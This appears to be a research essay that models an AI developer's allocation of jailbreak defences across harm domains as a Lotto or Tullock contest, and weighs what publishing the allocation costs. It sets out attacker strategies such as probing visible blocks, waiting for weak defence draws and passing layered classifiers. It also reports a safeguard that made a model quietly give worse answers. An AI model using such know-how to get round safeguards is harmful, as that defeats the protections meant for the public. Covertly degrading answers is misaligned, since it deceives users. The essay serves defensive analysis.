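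Errors in the values do moderate damage. Suppose the developer uses the values above, but biology and cyber are really worth 0.4 each. Cyber is then underdefended for its value, and an attacker who puts all 40 units there wins 0.27 instead of 0.20. If instead fraud is really worth 0.10 and biology 0.45, the attacker puts 10 units into fraud, which wins it for certain, and the other 30 into cyber, for a total of 0.25. This second mistake moves half as much value between domains as the first but does three quarters of the damage. The damage depends on the proportion by which a developer undervalues a domain, so the values of small domains that get little attention are worth rechecking.

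Budgets are harder to measure than values, because attack and defence need a common unit. The natural unit is an hour of skilled attack, so a defence that takes 50 hours to get through has a level of 50. Red-teaming gives a rough estimate of a defence's level. No comparable measure exists for the attackers' total effort, which automation can change quickly.

The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's budget precisely, because the ranges in the example depend only on the defender's own budget and values. If the attacker has 60 units instead of 40, the expected loss is 0.30, but the same rule is still the best available. The rule fails only when the attacker has a larger budget than the defender. An attacker with 200 units could match the maximum of all four ranges at once and take everything, whereas a defender who had planned for such an attacker would have held the loss to 0.75.

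Wrong assumptions about how the contest works can matter more than wrong numbers. The game assumes that the larger effort always wins, which may be wrong for jailbreaks, and that an attacker can work on every domain at once. In *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations*, Paarporn and Marden (2026) analyse an attacker who can contest only one domain at a time, which describes most individual criminals better. By their formulas, the expected loss in the running example is between 0.15 and 0.16. The defence that keeps the expected loss to at most 0.16 gives an average of about 63 units to biology, 37 to cyber and none to the other two domains, because an attacker who is certain to win chemical still gets only 0.15.

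The Lotto game also adds up losses domain by domain. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) starts from a weakest-link version, in which the defender loses everything if any domain is breached. With the same budgets and four domains, the attacker succeeds 69% of the time. The best defence also changes, with the defender drawing one random amount and giving it to every domain equally, including fraud. A developer that would face the same public outcry or government order after a breach in any domain is playing something closer to this game, even though few people would call a successful scam as bad as a successful bioweapon.

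## What revealing the allocation costs

With a secret, randomised allocation, the developer in the invented example loses 0.20 of the total value on average. Disclosure increases that loss by anywhere from nothing to more than 0.40, depending on what the developer discloses. The figures for the example below are original calculations, some based on published formulas.

### Publishing a fixed allocation

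If the developer commits to one allocation and publishes it, the attacker knows how much effort it takes to win each domain. Slightly more effort than the developer put into a domain wins it for certain, and anything less is wasted. The attacker's best plan is to target the domains that give the most value per unit of effort.

An equal split does badly when the attacker can see it. With 25 units in each domain, biology offers the attacker 0.02 of the total value per unit, cyber 0.012, and the other two much less. The attacker takes biology for 25 units and has 15 left. Its budget has to hold only on average, so it can bring 25 units to cyber three times out of five. The expected loss is 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68 of the total value.

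The defender can improve on this by moving defence units towards the domains where each unit of attack gains the most, until the gain is the same in all four. That happens when defence is proportional to value, at 50, 30, 15 and 5 units. Each unit of attack then gains 0.01 in any domain, so 40 units gain 0.40. Any other fixed allocation leaves some domain below its proportional share, and an attacker who starts with the domains that are least defended relative to their value gains more than 0.40.

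A defender with X units who publishes its full allocation loses Y/X to an attacker with Y units, provided Y is no larger than X. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, prove this as a special case of a more general theorem, and also prove that the proportional split is optimal. When the allocation is secret, the loss is Y/(2X), so publishing it doubles the loss.

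Publishing the allocation has the same effect here as halving the budget, because a developer who randomised 50 units in secret would also lose 0.40. A developer with a public allocation would need 200 units to bring the loss back to 0.20. Paarporn and colleagues show that secret resources are always at least twice as effective as public ones. The ratio is exactly two when the secret budget at least matches the attacker's, and it grows without limit as the defender gets weaker. For example, against an attacker with 40 units, 60 public units do no better than about 27 secret ones.

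An attacker at least as strong as the defender can exceed a published allocation in every domain and win everything. Publication does the most harm when the two are equally strong, since the developer would have kept half the value by staying secret. Publication also doubles the loss for a developer with ten times its attackers' resources, but only from 0.05 to 0.10 of the total value.

The doubling depends on the attacker being able to save up units. In the six-unit example, where budgets were strict, disclosure raised the loss only from one half to two thirds. Suppose no attacker in the present example could use more than 40 units. The developer could then publish an allocation of 40 units to biology, 40 to cyber, 20 to chemical and none to fraud. Nobody could take the first two domains, and the loss would be 0.20. Allocating the last 20 units randomly and in secret would reduce the loss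 to 0.15 or less, so secrecy would still help, but less than in the main example. Publication is therefore more dangerous when attackers can pool their work or run an automated attack for weeks than when each stops after a few hours.

### Publishing the rule but not the draw

A developer that randomises can publish its rule and still lose only 0.20, as long as it keeps the draw secret. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem explains why this result isn't specific to the example.

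Suppose one side must announce its mixed strategy before the other chooses. If the developer goes first, it can hold its loss to 0.20 by announcing its equilibrium rule, and if the attacker goes first, it can secure 0.20 by announcing its own. The minimax theorem proves that these two figures are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game, so going second gives no advantage. Keeping the best rule secret therefore gains the developer nothing against an attacker who plays well.

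*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Announcing "rock" is a mistake, but announcing that you will pick each option a third of the time gives your opponent no advantage. In any two-player zero-sum game, committing in advance to the best mixed strategy "does not hurt (or help) one bit".

Conitzer also distinguishes this from choosing at random which fixed plan to commit to, where the opponent sees the plan before acting and the randomness achieves nothing. In the Lotto game, it leaves the developer worse off. If the developer follows the equilibrium rule but publishes each draw, the attacker can wait for low draws, attacking biology only when its level is below about 63 units and the other domains only when they are below the same fraction of their maximum. This uses 40 units on average and wins the attacker 0.63 of the total value, compared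 with 0.40 against a fixed allocation. A developer that has to publish its current levels, perhaps because a regulator insists, would do better not to randomise them. *General Lotto Games with Scouts* (Brethouwer, van Ginkel and Lindelauf, 2024) studies the intermediate case, in which the draw leaks only some of the time.

A developer can also safely publish its average spending per domain, but only if the actual levels vary. If they are fixed, the averages reveal the allocation. No developer is known to randomise its defences, so publishing a breakdown of safety spending would probably be closer to the 0.40 case than to the 0.20 one, although attackers would still have to guess how much protection the money had bought.

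The theorem also applies only to the best rule. Suppose a developer misjudges its priorities and draws a level between 0 and 50 for every domain, including fraud. An attacker who doesn't know this and plays the equilibrium strategy from the original example wins 0.24. An attacker who has read the rule puts all 40 units into biology, takes it four times out of five, and wins 0.40. Keeping the rule secret can therefore help a developer that doubts its own priorities. But such a developer also has the most to gain from outsiders who might correct those priorities.

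Real conflicts are seldom exactly zero-sum. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies the protection of physical targets using games that are generally not zero-sum.

 

Conitzer reports that in such games, committing to the best mixed strategy can help the player who commits and, under mild assumptions about ties, never hurts them. In a broad class of security games, the best rule to announce is also an equilibrium rule when nothing is announced, so the defender doesn't need to know whether attackers have read its rule.

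### Publishing part of the allocation

Most real disclosures are partial, like Anthropic's figures on the strength of Fable 5's safeguards, which mostly concern cyber. Suppose the developer in the example publishes its exact level in cyber and keeps it fixed, while the other three domains stay random and secret. If cyber stays at 30 units, the attacker gains 0.30 by winning it and uses its remaining 10 units elsewhere at half the return. The developer's total loss is 0.35.

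The developer can reduce the loss by strengthening the exposed domain. With 46 units in cyber and 54 spread over the rest, the attacker again gets the same return from every domain, and the loss is 0.26. A domain with a published strength needs about 50% more defence than it would get on average in secret. By the same calculation, publishing one domain's exact level adds 0.20 times that domain's share of the total value to the loss, which is 0.01 for fraud and 0.10 for biology.

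A developer could instead publish a minimum allocation for every domain and add a secret, random amount on top. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (Vu and Loiseau, 2021) analyses games of this type, in which one side has resources in place before play begins and the opponent must beat the old and new resources combined. Paarporn and colleagues give the example of a computer network, where attackers usually know what the antivirus software can do but not where the operator has currently placed its intrusion detectors.

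Vu and Loiseau computed results for two players with equal budgets and four battlefields, one of them worth five times as much as each of the others. As one player moved more of its budget into the public part, its winnings fell from one half. When the public part was large, concentrating it on the most valuable battlefield worked better than spreading it equally. They left open the best way to divide the public part, and Paarporn and colleagues later proved that it is to divide it in proportion to the battlefields' values.

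The formula for the loss simplifies neatly. If a share s of the defender's budget is public and the attacker is no stronger than the defender, the expected loss is (Y/X) / (1 + √(1 − s²)). For the running example this gives:

| Share of budget public | Biology's published minimum | Biology's maximum | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 0.200 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 98 | 0.203 |
| 50% | 25 | 93 | 0.214 |
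| 75% | 37.5 | 83 | 0.241 |
| 90% | 45 | 72 | 0.279 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0.400 |

Publishing the first half of the budget barely lowers the defender's payoff, but publishing the last tenth lowers it by 0.12. In the row for 50%, biology gets its minimum of 25 units about 27% of the time, and otherwise its level is equally likely to be anywhere from 25 to 93. An attacker still has to bring 93 units to be sure of winning, nearly as many as when everything was secret. The attacker wins at most 0.0054 per unit, compared with 0.005 under full secrecy.

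This is a better way to reassure a regulator than the earlier compromise, which kept biology between 25 and 75 units at an expected loss of 0.27. It guarantees the same minimum, but its higher maximum reduces the expected loss to 0.21. The table also suggests that a developer that has already published most of its allocation should be careful about publishing the rest, provided the rest does vary.

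Public defences may also be cheaper, since nobody has to hide them or keep moving them. Paarporn and colleagues work out the best mix when public and secret defences have different prices. If a public unit costs half as much as a secret one, a developer with money for 100 secret units should buy 133 public and 33 secret units. Its loss then falls to 0.15, which is lower than with complete secrecy. A developer with more resources than its attackers should make some, but not all, of its defence public whenever public units are cheaper.

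Revealing information about the random part does much more harm. *The Value of Compromising Strategic Intent in General Lotto Games* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) considers an opponent who learns only whether the amount drawn is above or below a known threshold. In the paper's example, a player with 10 units facing one with 7 wins 65% of the time without this information and 73% with it. Applied to a single domain with 100 units of defence and 40 of attack, the paper's formulas give a loss of up to 0.27, even though the defender knows the threshold and adjusts its rule. The loss is largest when the threshold equals the defender's average.

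That one yes-or-no answer raises the loss by nearly five times as much as publishing half the budget as a minimum. The true figure could be higher, because the attacker in the model must keep to its average budget after either answer and so can't save effort for when the defence is low. A developer that announced each month whether its biology defences were above their usual level would be giving this kind of answer. A permanent tier of safeguards, such as Anthropic's ASL-3, works more like a published minimum.

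These disclosures all leave the defender worse off, but Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021) find in *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* that a stronger player sometimes gains by publicly committing more to one battlefield than its opponent could match.

### An attacker who can try only one domain

In the calculations so far, the attacker can work on every domain at once. Paarporn and Marden's main example for an attacker limited to one domain at a time has three domains, worth 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the total, and a defender with a budget of 1. If the allocation is secret, the expected loss is about 0.20 when the attacker's budget is 0.5, and 0.30 when it is 1.

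They don't consider a published allocation, but we can calculate the loss. The attacker now has two scarce things, its effort and its choice of target. An undefended domain is no longer a free extra, because taking it means giving up the chance to take a better one. The defender can therefore ignore any domain worth less than some cut-off μ and defend the others in proportion to the value they have above it. The expected loss is the smallest value, over all μ of zero or more, of

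(Y/X) · Σ max(v − μ, 0) + μ

where v is the value of each domain and the sum runs over all of them. When the attacker's budget is 0.5, a cut-off of 1/6 is optimal. The defender puts two thirds of its budget into the first domain, one third into the second and nothing into the last, and the loss is 0.5 × (1/3 + 1/6) + 1/6 = 0.42. When the attacker's budget is 1, the defender puts everything into the first domain and loses 0.50.

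| Attacker's budget | One domain, secret | One domain, published | All domains, secret | All domains, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When an attacker can hit only one target, publishing the allocation still roughly doubles the defender's loss to the two weaker attackers. Publication does less damage at equal budgets, because the attacker can never win more than the most valuable domain. The one-target limit doesn't reduce what the weakest attacker in the table gets from a published allocation, since that attacker can put all its effort into one well-chosen target.

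In the four-domain example, the loss against an attacker of this kind was between 0.15 and 0.16 when the allocation was secret. Publishing an allocation of 70 units in biology, 30 in cyber and none in the other two domains raises the loss to 0.35. The increase is close to the 0.20 found for an attacker who can work in every domain, so how much publication raises the loss doesn't depend much on whether the attacker can do so.

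Paarporn and Marden also find that, oddly, a weak attacker facing a secret allocation most often attacks the least valuable domain. In the strategy they calculate for budgets of 0.1 and 0.25, the attacker picks the most valuable domain 18% of the time, the middle one 27% and the least valuable one 55%, in inverse proportion to their values. An extra unit of defence is most useful in a domain that is both valuable and often attacked. These probabilities make value multiplied by attack frequency the same in every domain, so the defender has no obvious place to concentrate. If the attacker usually went for the most valuable domain, the defender could move its resources there. Stronger attackers with a budget of 0.5 or 1 ignore the least valuable domain, and those with 1.5 attack only the most valuable.

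In the defence that Paarporn and Marden calculate against the weak attacker, about half the budget still goes to the most valuable domain, even though few attacks occur there. So if a developer saw that most jailbreak attempts were aimed at minor harms, that alone would not be a reason to move its defences towards those harms.

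## Whether jailbreak defence is a winner-take-all contest

Publishing a fixed allocation doubled the expected loss in the invented example because an attacker who knew that biology had 50 units could win it outright with slightly more than that. If 50 units of attack gave only an even chance of success, and 51 a slightly better one, knowing the exact figure would help the attacker much less.

### When effort only improves the odds

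Economists often model such contests with a rule that Gordon Tullock introduced. If the developer puts x units into a domain and the attacker puts in y, the attacker wins the domain with probability y/(x + y). An attacker who matches the developer's effort has an even chance of winning, and one who doubles it has a two-in-three chance. Paarporn and Marden explain that the formula can also represent the share of a domain's value that the attacker takes for certain. The expected loss is the same under both interpretations.

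Neither side needs to randomise under this rule. *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games* (Duffy and Matros, 2015) extends a 1958 result about advertising budgets and proves that the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which each side divides its budget in proportion to the domains' values. In the example, the developer puts 50, 30, 15 and 5 units into the four domains, and the attacker puts in 20, 12, 6 and 2. The attacker has a two in seven chance of winning each domain, so the expected loss is Y/(X + Y) = 40/140 = 0.29.

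Publishing the allocation doesn't change that figure. The defender has 50 units in biology, where the attacker's first unit adds about 0.01 to its expected winnings and its twentieth adds about half as much. The attacker's last unit in each of the other domains adds as much as its twentieth in biology, so it can't gain by moving any. An attacker who read the allocation and put all 40 units into biology would win only 0.22.

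Revealing even a poor allocation adds little to the developer's loss. A developer that gave each domain 25 units would lose 0.35 to an attacker who wrongly expected a proportional split, and 0.36 to one who knew the actual split. When the larger effort always won, publishing the same equal split led to a loss of 0.68.

The proportional split also limits the loss to 0.29 whatever the attacker wants. If the attacker values the domains differently, the equilibrium changes, but *The lottery Blotto game* (Osório, 2013) shows how to calculate every equilibrium in fixed plans for any set of values. Nobody can do this for the original Blotto game.

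### How decisive an advantage has to be

Most real contests probably fall between these two rules. A common way to cover the range is to raise both efforts to a power r, so that the attacker wins with probability yʳ/(xʳ + yʳ). Tullock's rule has r = 1, and as r grows the contest approaches winner-take-all. The table gives original calculations for the running example. They assume budgets that hold on average and a proportional split when the developer publishes.

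| Steepness r | Attacker's chance with twice the defender's effort | Loss if secret | Loss if published | Cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Secrecy doesn't help the developer here until r passes 2. When r is well above 1, small efforts achieve almost nothing, so the attacker saves its effort for fewer, larger attacks. At r = 2, its best attack on biology is 50 units, the same as the defence, and succeeds half the time. At r = 10, its best attack is about 62 units and succeeds nine times in ten. An attacker that aims just above the defence needs to know the defence's level, so a developer can gain by varying that level in secret.

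The secret loss stops falling at 0.20 because a little luck makes no difference to the equilibrium. *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction* (Ewerhart, 2017) gives conditions under which a slightly noisy contest gives both sides exactly the same payoffs as a winner-take-all contest. For a single contest between two players, r above 2 is enough. But the threshold of 2 for publication depends on flexible budgets. For strict budgets, *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* proves that an equilibrium in fixed plans always exists when r is at most 1, and constructs cases where none exists once r exceeds 1 on just one battlefield. With strict budgets, secrecy might therefore have some value when r is between 1 and 2.

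### What is known about steepness

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) has the best available data on how success rises with effort. As a baseline for their tests of attacks and defences, Luo and Han repeatedly sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to six language models. An average of 23% of the requests succeeded at least once in 5 tries, 30% in 15, 34% in 36 and 37% in 80. The success rate less than doubled when the number of tries rose sixteenfold.

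Fitting the formula to the first and last of these points gives a steepness between 0.2 and 0.3 for five of the models. For the sixth, an open model called Vicuna, success rose from 58% to 98%, which gives a steepness of about 1.3. All six values are below 2, but they are weak evidence about a well-defended model today, because the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4 and repeating a plain request is about the least skilled form of attack. Averaging over requests also flattens the curve, because some requests succeed right away and others almost never do.

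With random search, the chance of success also rises smoothly with spending. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives the average price of finding a jailbreak, but not how the chance of success grows with spending. If each random attempt has the same small chance of working, an attacker who spends y when the average price is x succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−y/x). Spending the average price gives a 63% chance of success, and spending twice as much gives 86%. Under this rule, the expected loss in the running example is 0.33, whether or not the allocation is public.

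Skilled attackers learn from partial successes rather than searching at random, which may make the time they need more predictable and the contest steeper. The harm can also have a threshold. Suppose an attack needs ten correct answers, and a jailbreak has an independent 90% chance of producing each one. It will produce all ten 35% of the time. At 99% per answer, that rises to 90%, so a small improvement in the jailbreak more than doubles the attack's chance of success. Anthropic notes in its draft severity scale that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a harm that has several. Biological misuse is therefore probably closer to winner-take-all than fraud, where one convincing message may be useful by itself.

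A developer could measure steepness directly by giving a few dozen equally skilled teams the same model and domain, letting them work separately, and recording when each first finds a universal jailbreak. Under the formula, the time by which three quarters of the teams have succeeded is 9^(1/r) times the time by which one quarter have. If this ratio is above 3, r is below 2, and publishing a proportional allocation does not weaken the defence in this model. A ratio of 1.25 would mean that r is about 10. The teams need similar skill because large differences would spread out the times and make the contest look smoother than it is for any one attacker.

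### How long a win lasts

The game also treats a domain as won or lost once, whereas a developer can repair its safeguards after a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker takes 30 days on average to find a working jailbreak, uses it until the developer blocks it 18 days later, and then starts searching again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for 18 days out of every 48, or 38% of the time. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after 3 days instead, this falls to 9%.

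In general, the share of time a domain is open is the repair time divided by the sum of the repair time and the search time. If doubling the attacking effort halves the search time and doubling the defence doubles it, this share again follows Tullock's rule, with the attacker's effort multiplied by a constant that grows with the repair time. A contest that is winner-take-all on any given day can therefore have results that vary smoothly with effort when averaged over a year. If repair takes equally long in every domain, a proportional allocation is again best, and publishing it does not weaken the defence.

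Blocking a jailbreak after it has been used only limits harms that build up while the domain is open, such as a stream of scams. Someone who needs a model's help once, to get past one obstacle in making a weapon, loses nothing when the developer blocks the technique afterwards. An attacker can also shorten the time between working jailbreaks by looking for the next one while using the current one.

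There is little public evidence on how long jailbreaks take to fix. Anthropic announced its fix for the Amazon technique 18 days into Fable 5's suspension, so the delay does not measure how long attackers could have used the technique. The company says it will start deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its draft severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental ability of the model and take a long time to fix.

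To fill this gap, developers would need to record when each serious jailbreak was first misused, when it was discovered and when it was fixed. A bug bounty supplies only the last two dates. Developers could look for the first misuse by searching stored conversations for the signature of a newly discovered technique, where their privacy rules allow it.

### When one breach opens every domain

A jailbreak that worked equally well in every domain would change the problem more, turning it into the weakest-link game, in which a breach in one domain loses the defender all of them. The proportional allocation does very badly here, because an attacker could win all four domains by putting just over 5 units into fraud.

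In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) analyse a version in which Tullock's rule decides each front and effort reduces each side's payoff instead of coming out of a fixed budget. The attacker spreads its effort over every front, because the first units of effort on each front raise its chance of winning the most. With four fronts, a defender who values success at 200 spends 16.1 on each, and an attacker who values it at 40 spends 3.2. The defender spends five times as much but holds all four fronts only 48% of the time. If the attacker values success at 80 instead, the defender sometimes spends nothing. With many fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if it has an advantage on each one.

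The attacker behaves quite differently when the side that puts more effort into a target is certain to win it. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, prove that in a weakest-link network the attacker then attacks at most one target, chosen at random. The defender covers every target with a random amount of effort, or sometimes covers none if the attacker's prize is large enough.

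*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) tested both predictions on 96 students, who played for money with four targets and the prizes given above. Under the winner-take-all rule, attackers behaved much as predicted, attacking at most one target in 89% of rounds with the low prize and 81% with the high one. Under Tullock's rule, the prediction was that they would attack all four targets, but they did so in only 24% of rounds with the low prize and 32% with the high one. More than half the time, they still attacked one target or none.

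Attacking a single target seems to have been a mistake. When Kovenock and colleagues left out players who had spent far too much, attacks on a single target earned 3.83 on average with the low prize, compared with 6.66 for attacks on all four. In the full sample the gap nearly disappears, because many of the overspenders had attacked all four targets. The students chose their amounts without seeing the defender's, so the experiment does not show what disclosure would have done. But it suggests that real attackers may pick a single target even when spreading out is optimal in theory.

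Paarporn and Marden give a simple way to understand the 69% chance of a breach calculated earlier for the running example. A defender with four weakest-link targets does as badly as if the attacker had 160 units, four times its actual budget. Publishing an equal split of 25 units per domain raises the chance to 100%, because the attacker can put all 40 of its units into one domain and win it. Under Tullock's rule with strict budgets, both sides divide their effort equally and the attacker succeeds 74% of the time, whether or not it knows the defender's allocation.

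In both versions the best defence is equally strong everywhere, so a map of where defences are concentrated would reveal nothing. Only the overall level of defence could be worth hiding. But a developer that left one domain weakly defended would have good reason to hide it, because attackers could use that domain to get into all the others.

The evidence suggests that jailbreaks carry over only partly from one domain to another. The UK AI Security Institute found a 30-to-1 gap between biological misuse and other harmful content, which it would not have found if any easy technique had worked in every domain. Grok 4.5's better results in biology in FAR.AI's tests also support this, subject to the doubts about the automated judge. Where a developer runs separate classifiers for separate harms, as Anthropic does for some, a technique that gets past one will not necessarily get past another.

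Anthropic reported that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and by "universal" it meant a technique that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Such a technique might unlock nothing in biology. But if several domains have no classifier of their own, a technique that defeats the model's refusals in one may well defeat them in the rest, so a developer should treat those domains as one battlefield with their combined value.

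FAR.AI's method could show how often jailbreaks transfer between domains, since it tries the same candidates in all five. For each pair of domains, one would calculate the percentage of jailbreaks universal in the first that are also universal in the second. Figures near 100% would support the weakest-link model, and figures close to the overall success rate in the second domain would support separate battlefields. The test needs a model weak enough to yield dozens of jailbreaks, so we could not yet learn much from it about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

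### Shared and layered defences

Some safeguards protect several domains at once. Suppose the developer spends 20 of its 100 units on a general classifier that adds 20 units to every domain, and attackers know about it. If the developer randomises the other 80 units in secret, the expected loss is 0.14. If it publishes the best fixed allocation of those units, the loss is 0.27. Secrecy reduces the loss by 0.13, compared with 0.20 without the classifier, and the classifier lowers the loss in both cases.

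These figures rest on two assumptions that favour the general classifier, that it works as well in each domain as a specialised classifier and that an attacker who gets past it in one domain has to start again in the next. If one technique defeats it everywhere, the attacker has to commit those 20 units only once.

Account bans and identity checks make attacks harder in every domain instead of strengthening a particular one. If they make an attacker's resources half as effective, its 40 units count as 20. In the winner-take-all game, the loss then falls from 0.20 to 0.10 when the allocation is secret and from 0.40 to 0.20 when it is public, so the extra loss from publishing also halves. Under Tullock's rule, the loss falls from 0.29 to 0.17. To measure how much bans slow attackers, a developer could ban one group of testers as usual and never ban another, then compare how long each group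 takes to find a jailbreak.

The idea of "more effort" is less simple when a domain has several layers of defence. Kovenock and Roberson call a set of targets a best-shot network if the defender keeps the whole set by holding any one target. A layered defence is a best-shot network, since refusals, classifiers and access controls must all fail before the attacker gets dangerous help. In their model, an attacker who chooses such a network has to attack every target in it.

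The effort needed to get past layered defences depends on whether the attacker can solve the layers one at a time. Suppose there are three layers and each lets through one harmful attempt in ten. Solving them separately would take about 30 attempts on average. If a single attempt has to pass all three, and the layers fail independently, the average is 1,000. Two developers could therefore spend the same amount on a domain and get very different protection, so a published budget is a poor guide to strength. Solving the layers in turn would also make the total time more predictable, which would push the contest towards winner-take-all. If the attacker has to pass them all at once, the chance of success still changes gradually with effort, as in random search.

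Luo and Han's results support layering in general. Across 19 attacks and 15 defences, they found that no single defence was always best, but that well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. They tested defences against attacks mostly on two old models, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and used only single-message attacks.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because an input that confuses one AI system may confuse another trained on similar examples. A developer can check this by running the same attacks against each layer alone and then against all of them together. If three layers each let through a tenth of the attacks and fail independently, about a thousandth of the attacks will get past all three. If a fiftieth get past instead, the layers share some weaknesses. Outsiders can't run this test on a deployed model, since they can't switch its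 layers off.

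## What attackers can learn without being told

The harm from publishing an allocation is the difference between what attackers gain with the information and what they gain without it. In the analysis so far, attackers have known nothing about the current allocation unless the developer published it. But anyone with an account can test a model's defences, so attackers would find out some of this information even if the developer didn't publish it.

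### What the model's responses reveal

Coverage is the easiest part to discover. Fable 5 notifies users of blocks, so a single blocked question can reveal that a domain has a classifier. A ban reveals that the developer monitors accounts, but it is less informative because it comes later and the user may not know which conversation led to it. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute have shown that probing has succeeded against deployed safeguards.

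Anthropic briefly tried to give attackers less information. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a safeguard against using the model for frontier AI development. The safeguard made Fable 5 give worse answers to such requests, with no sign to the user that this was happening. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The system card disclosed the policy, so what the safeguard covered was public, and only its use in a particular conversation was hidden.

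Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic soon agreed to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that robustness takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and flag very few harmless requests, which let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic now calls this the wrong trade-off.

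### Working until the defence gives way

Strength is harder to discover. If the biology defences take 50 units of effort to get through, an attacker working alone has to spend about 50 units to find that out, and by then it has got through. Keeping strength secret may still help less than this suggests, because someone looking for a jailbreak can usually work a little at a time and stop when they succeed, whereas the Lotto game assumes that attackers commit their effort in advance.

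Suppose the developer in the running example follows the secret equilibrium rule, so that biology's level is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. An attacker who picks biology and works until it succeeds uses 50 units on average and wins 0.5 of the total value, or 0.01 per unit. The other domains give the same return, so an attacker with 40 units wins 0.40, the same as it would win from a published proportional allocation. (This section's calculations for the running example are original.)

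No other way of randomising would help the defender. It has 100 units on average, so an attacker that always worked until it succeeded would need an average of 100 units to take all four domains. With 40 units, it can take at least 40% of the value. Secrecy does not reduce the loss to such an attacker, but it halves the loss to one that commits its effort in advance.

Most real attackers probably fall between committing in advance and working gradually, since they may have to hire people, build tools or buy accounts before they know how hard the job will be. The advantage of working gradually also shrinks for attackers who have to give up early. An attacker who abandons biology after 40 units wins 0.00625 per unit there, not much more than the 0.005 from committing in advance.

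### When the draw leaks

An attacker that learns the current levels before starting can do better still, because it can skip strong defences and wait for weak ones. As calculated earlier, it then gets 0.63 of the total value if the developer uses the equilibrium rule, compared with 0.40 if the developer publishes a proportional allocation. In general, the developer loses a share √(Y/X) of the total value when attackers see the draw.

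Leaks are likely because safeguards change slowly. Fable 5's broad biology block, for example, stayed in place for about 40 days of general availability. If that block had been chosen at random, every attempt in those weeks would still have faced the same block, and later attackers could have learned from earlier ones.

Suppose attackers commit their effort in advance and know the draw with probability q. The developer's expected loss is 0.20 when they don't know it and 0.63 when they do, for an average of 0.20 + 0.43q. This exceeds 0.40 once q is above 46%. Writing ρ for the ratio Y/X, publishing a proportional allocation is better than the secret rule when

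q > √ρ / (2 − √ρ).

This formula assumes that attackers use the same amount of effort on average whether or not they know the draw. If they can save their effort for when they know it, the threshold falls to ρ.

| Attacker's budget as a share of the defender's | Loss if secret | Loss if published | Loss if the draw leaks | Leak probability above which publishing is better | The same, if attackers save effort for leaks |
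|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 19% | 10% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 46% | 40% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

A leak increases a weaker attacker's winnings by a larger factor. An attacker with 10 units against 100 can win a tenth of the value against a published proportional allocation. If it can see each draw, it attacks biology only when the defence there is below about 32 units, uses 16 units on average when it attacks, and wins more than three times as much overall. An attacker as strong as the defender gains nothing from choosing when to attack, because it can already win everything against a published allocation.

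These thresholds also limit how long a developer can keep a draw. If attackers need ten days to work out a new draw and attack at a steady rate, a developer facing 40 units of attack has to redraw at least every 18 days for the secret rule to beat publication, and one facing 10 units has to redraw about every 12 days. If a draw lasted 40 days, attackers would know it for three quarters of that time.

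A developer that expects leaks could publish a high minimum for each domain and randomise only the amount above it. With 90% of the budget in the public minimum, the loss is 0.28 if the draw stays secret and 0.44 if it leaks, so this rule does better than full publication if the leak probability is below 73%. This again assumes that attackers can't save their effort for leaks. If they can, no random rule does better than a published proportional allocation once q reaches ρ, because an attacker who sees the draw can always find targets worth at least 0.01 per unit.

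### When only one domain leaks

Attackers may learn the level of defence in one domain and have to infer the rest. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows that the outcome then depends heavily on how the defender randomises. In its example, two guards protect four targets. If either of the first two targets is attacked, the defender loses 2 points if it is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded. For the other two, the defender loses 1 point or gains 2. Without leaks, the defender can break even on average by guarding each of the first two targets two thirds of the time and each of the others one third of the time.

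Now suppose the attacker can see whether the first target has a guard. If the defender always guards either the first two targets or the last two, this reveals where both guards are, and the defender's average result is −1.33. Mixing the pairs while guarding each target just as often improves the result to −0.89. The best plan is to guard the first target every time and randomise only the other guard, so that the attacker learns nothing by looking. This gives an average result of −0.33.

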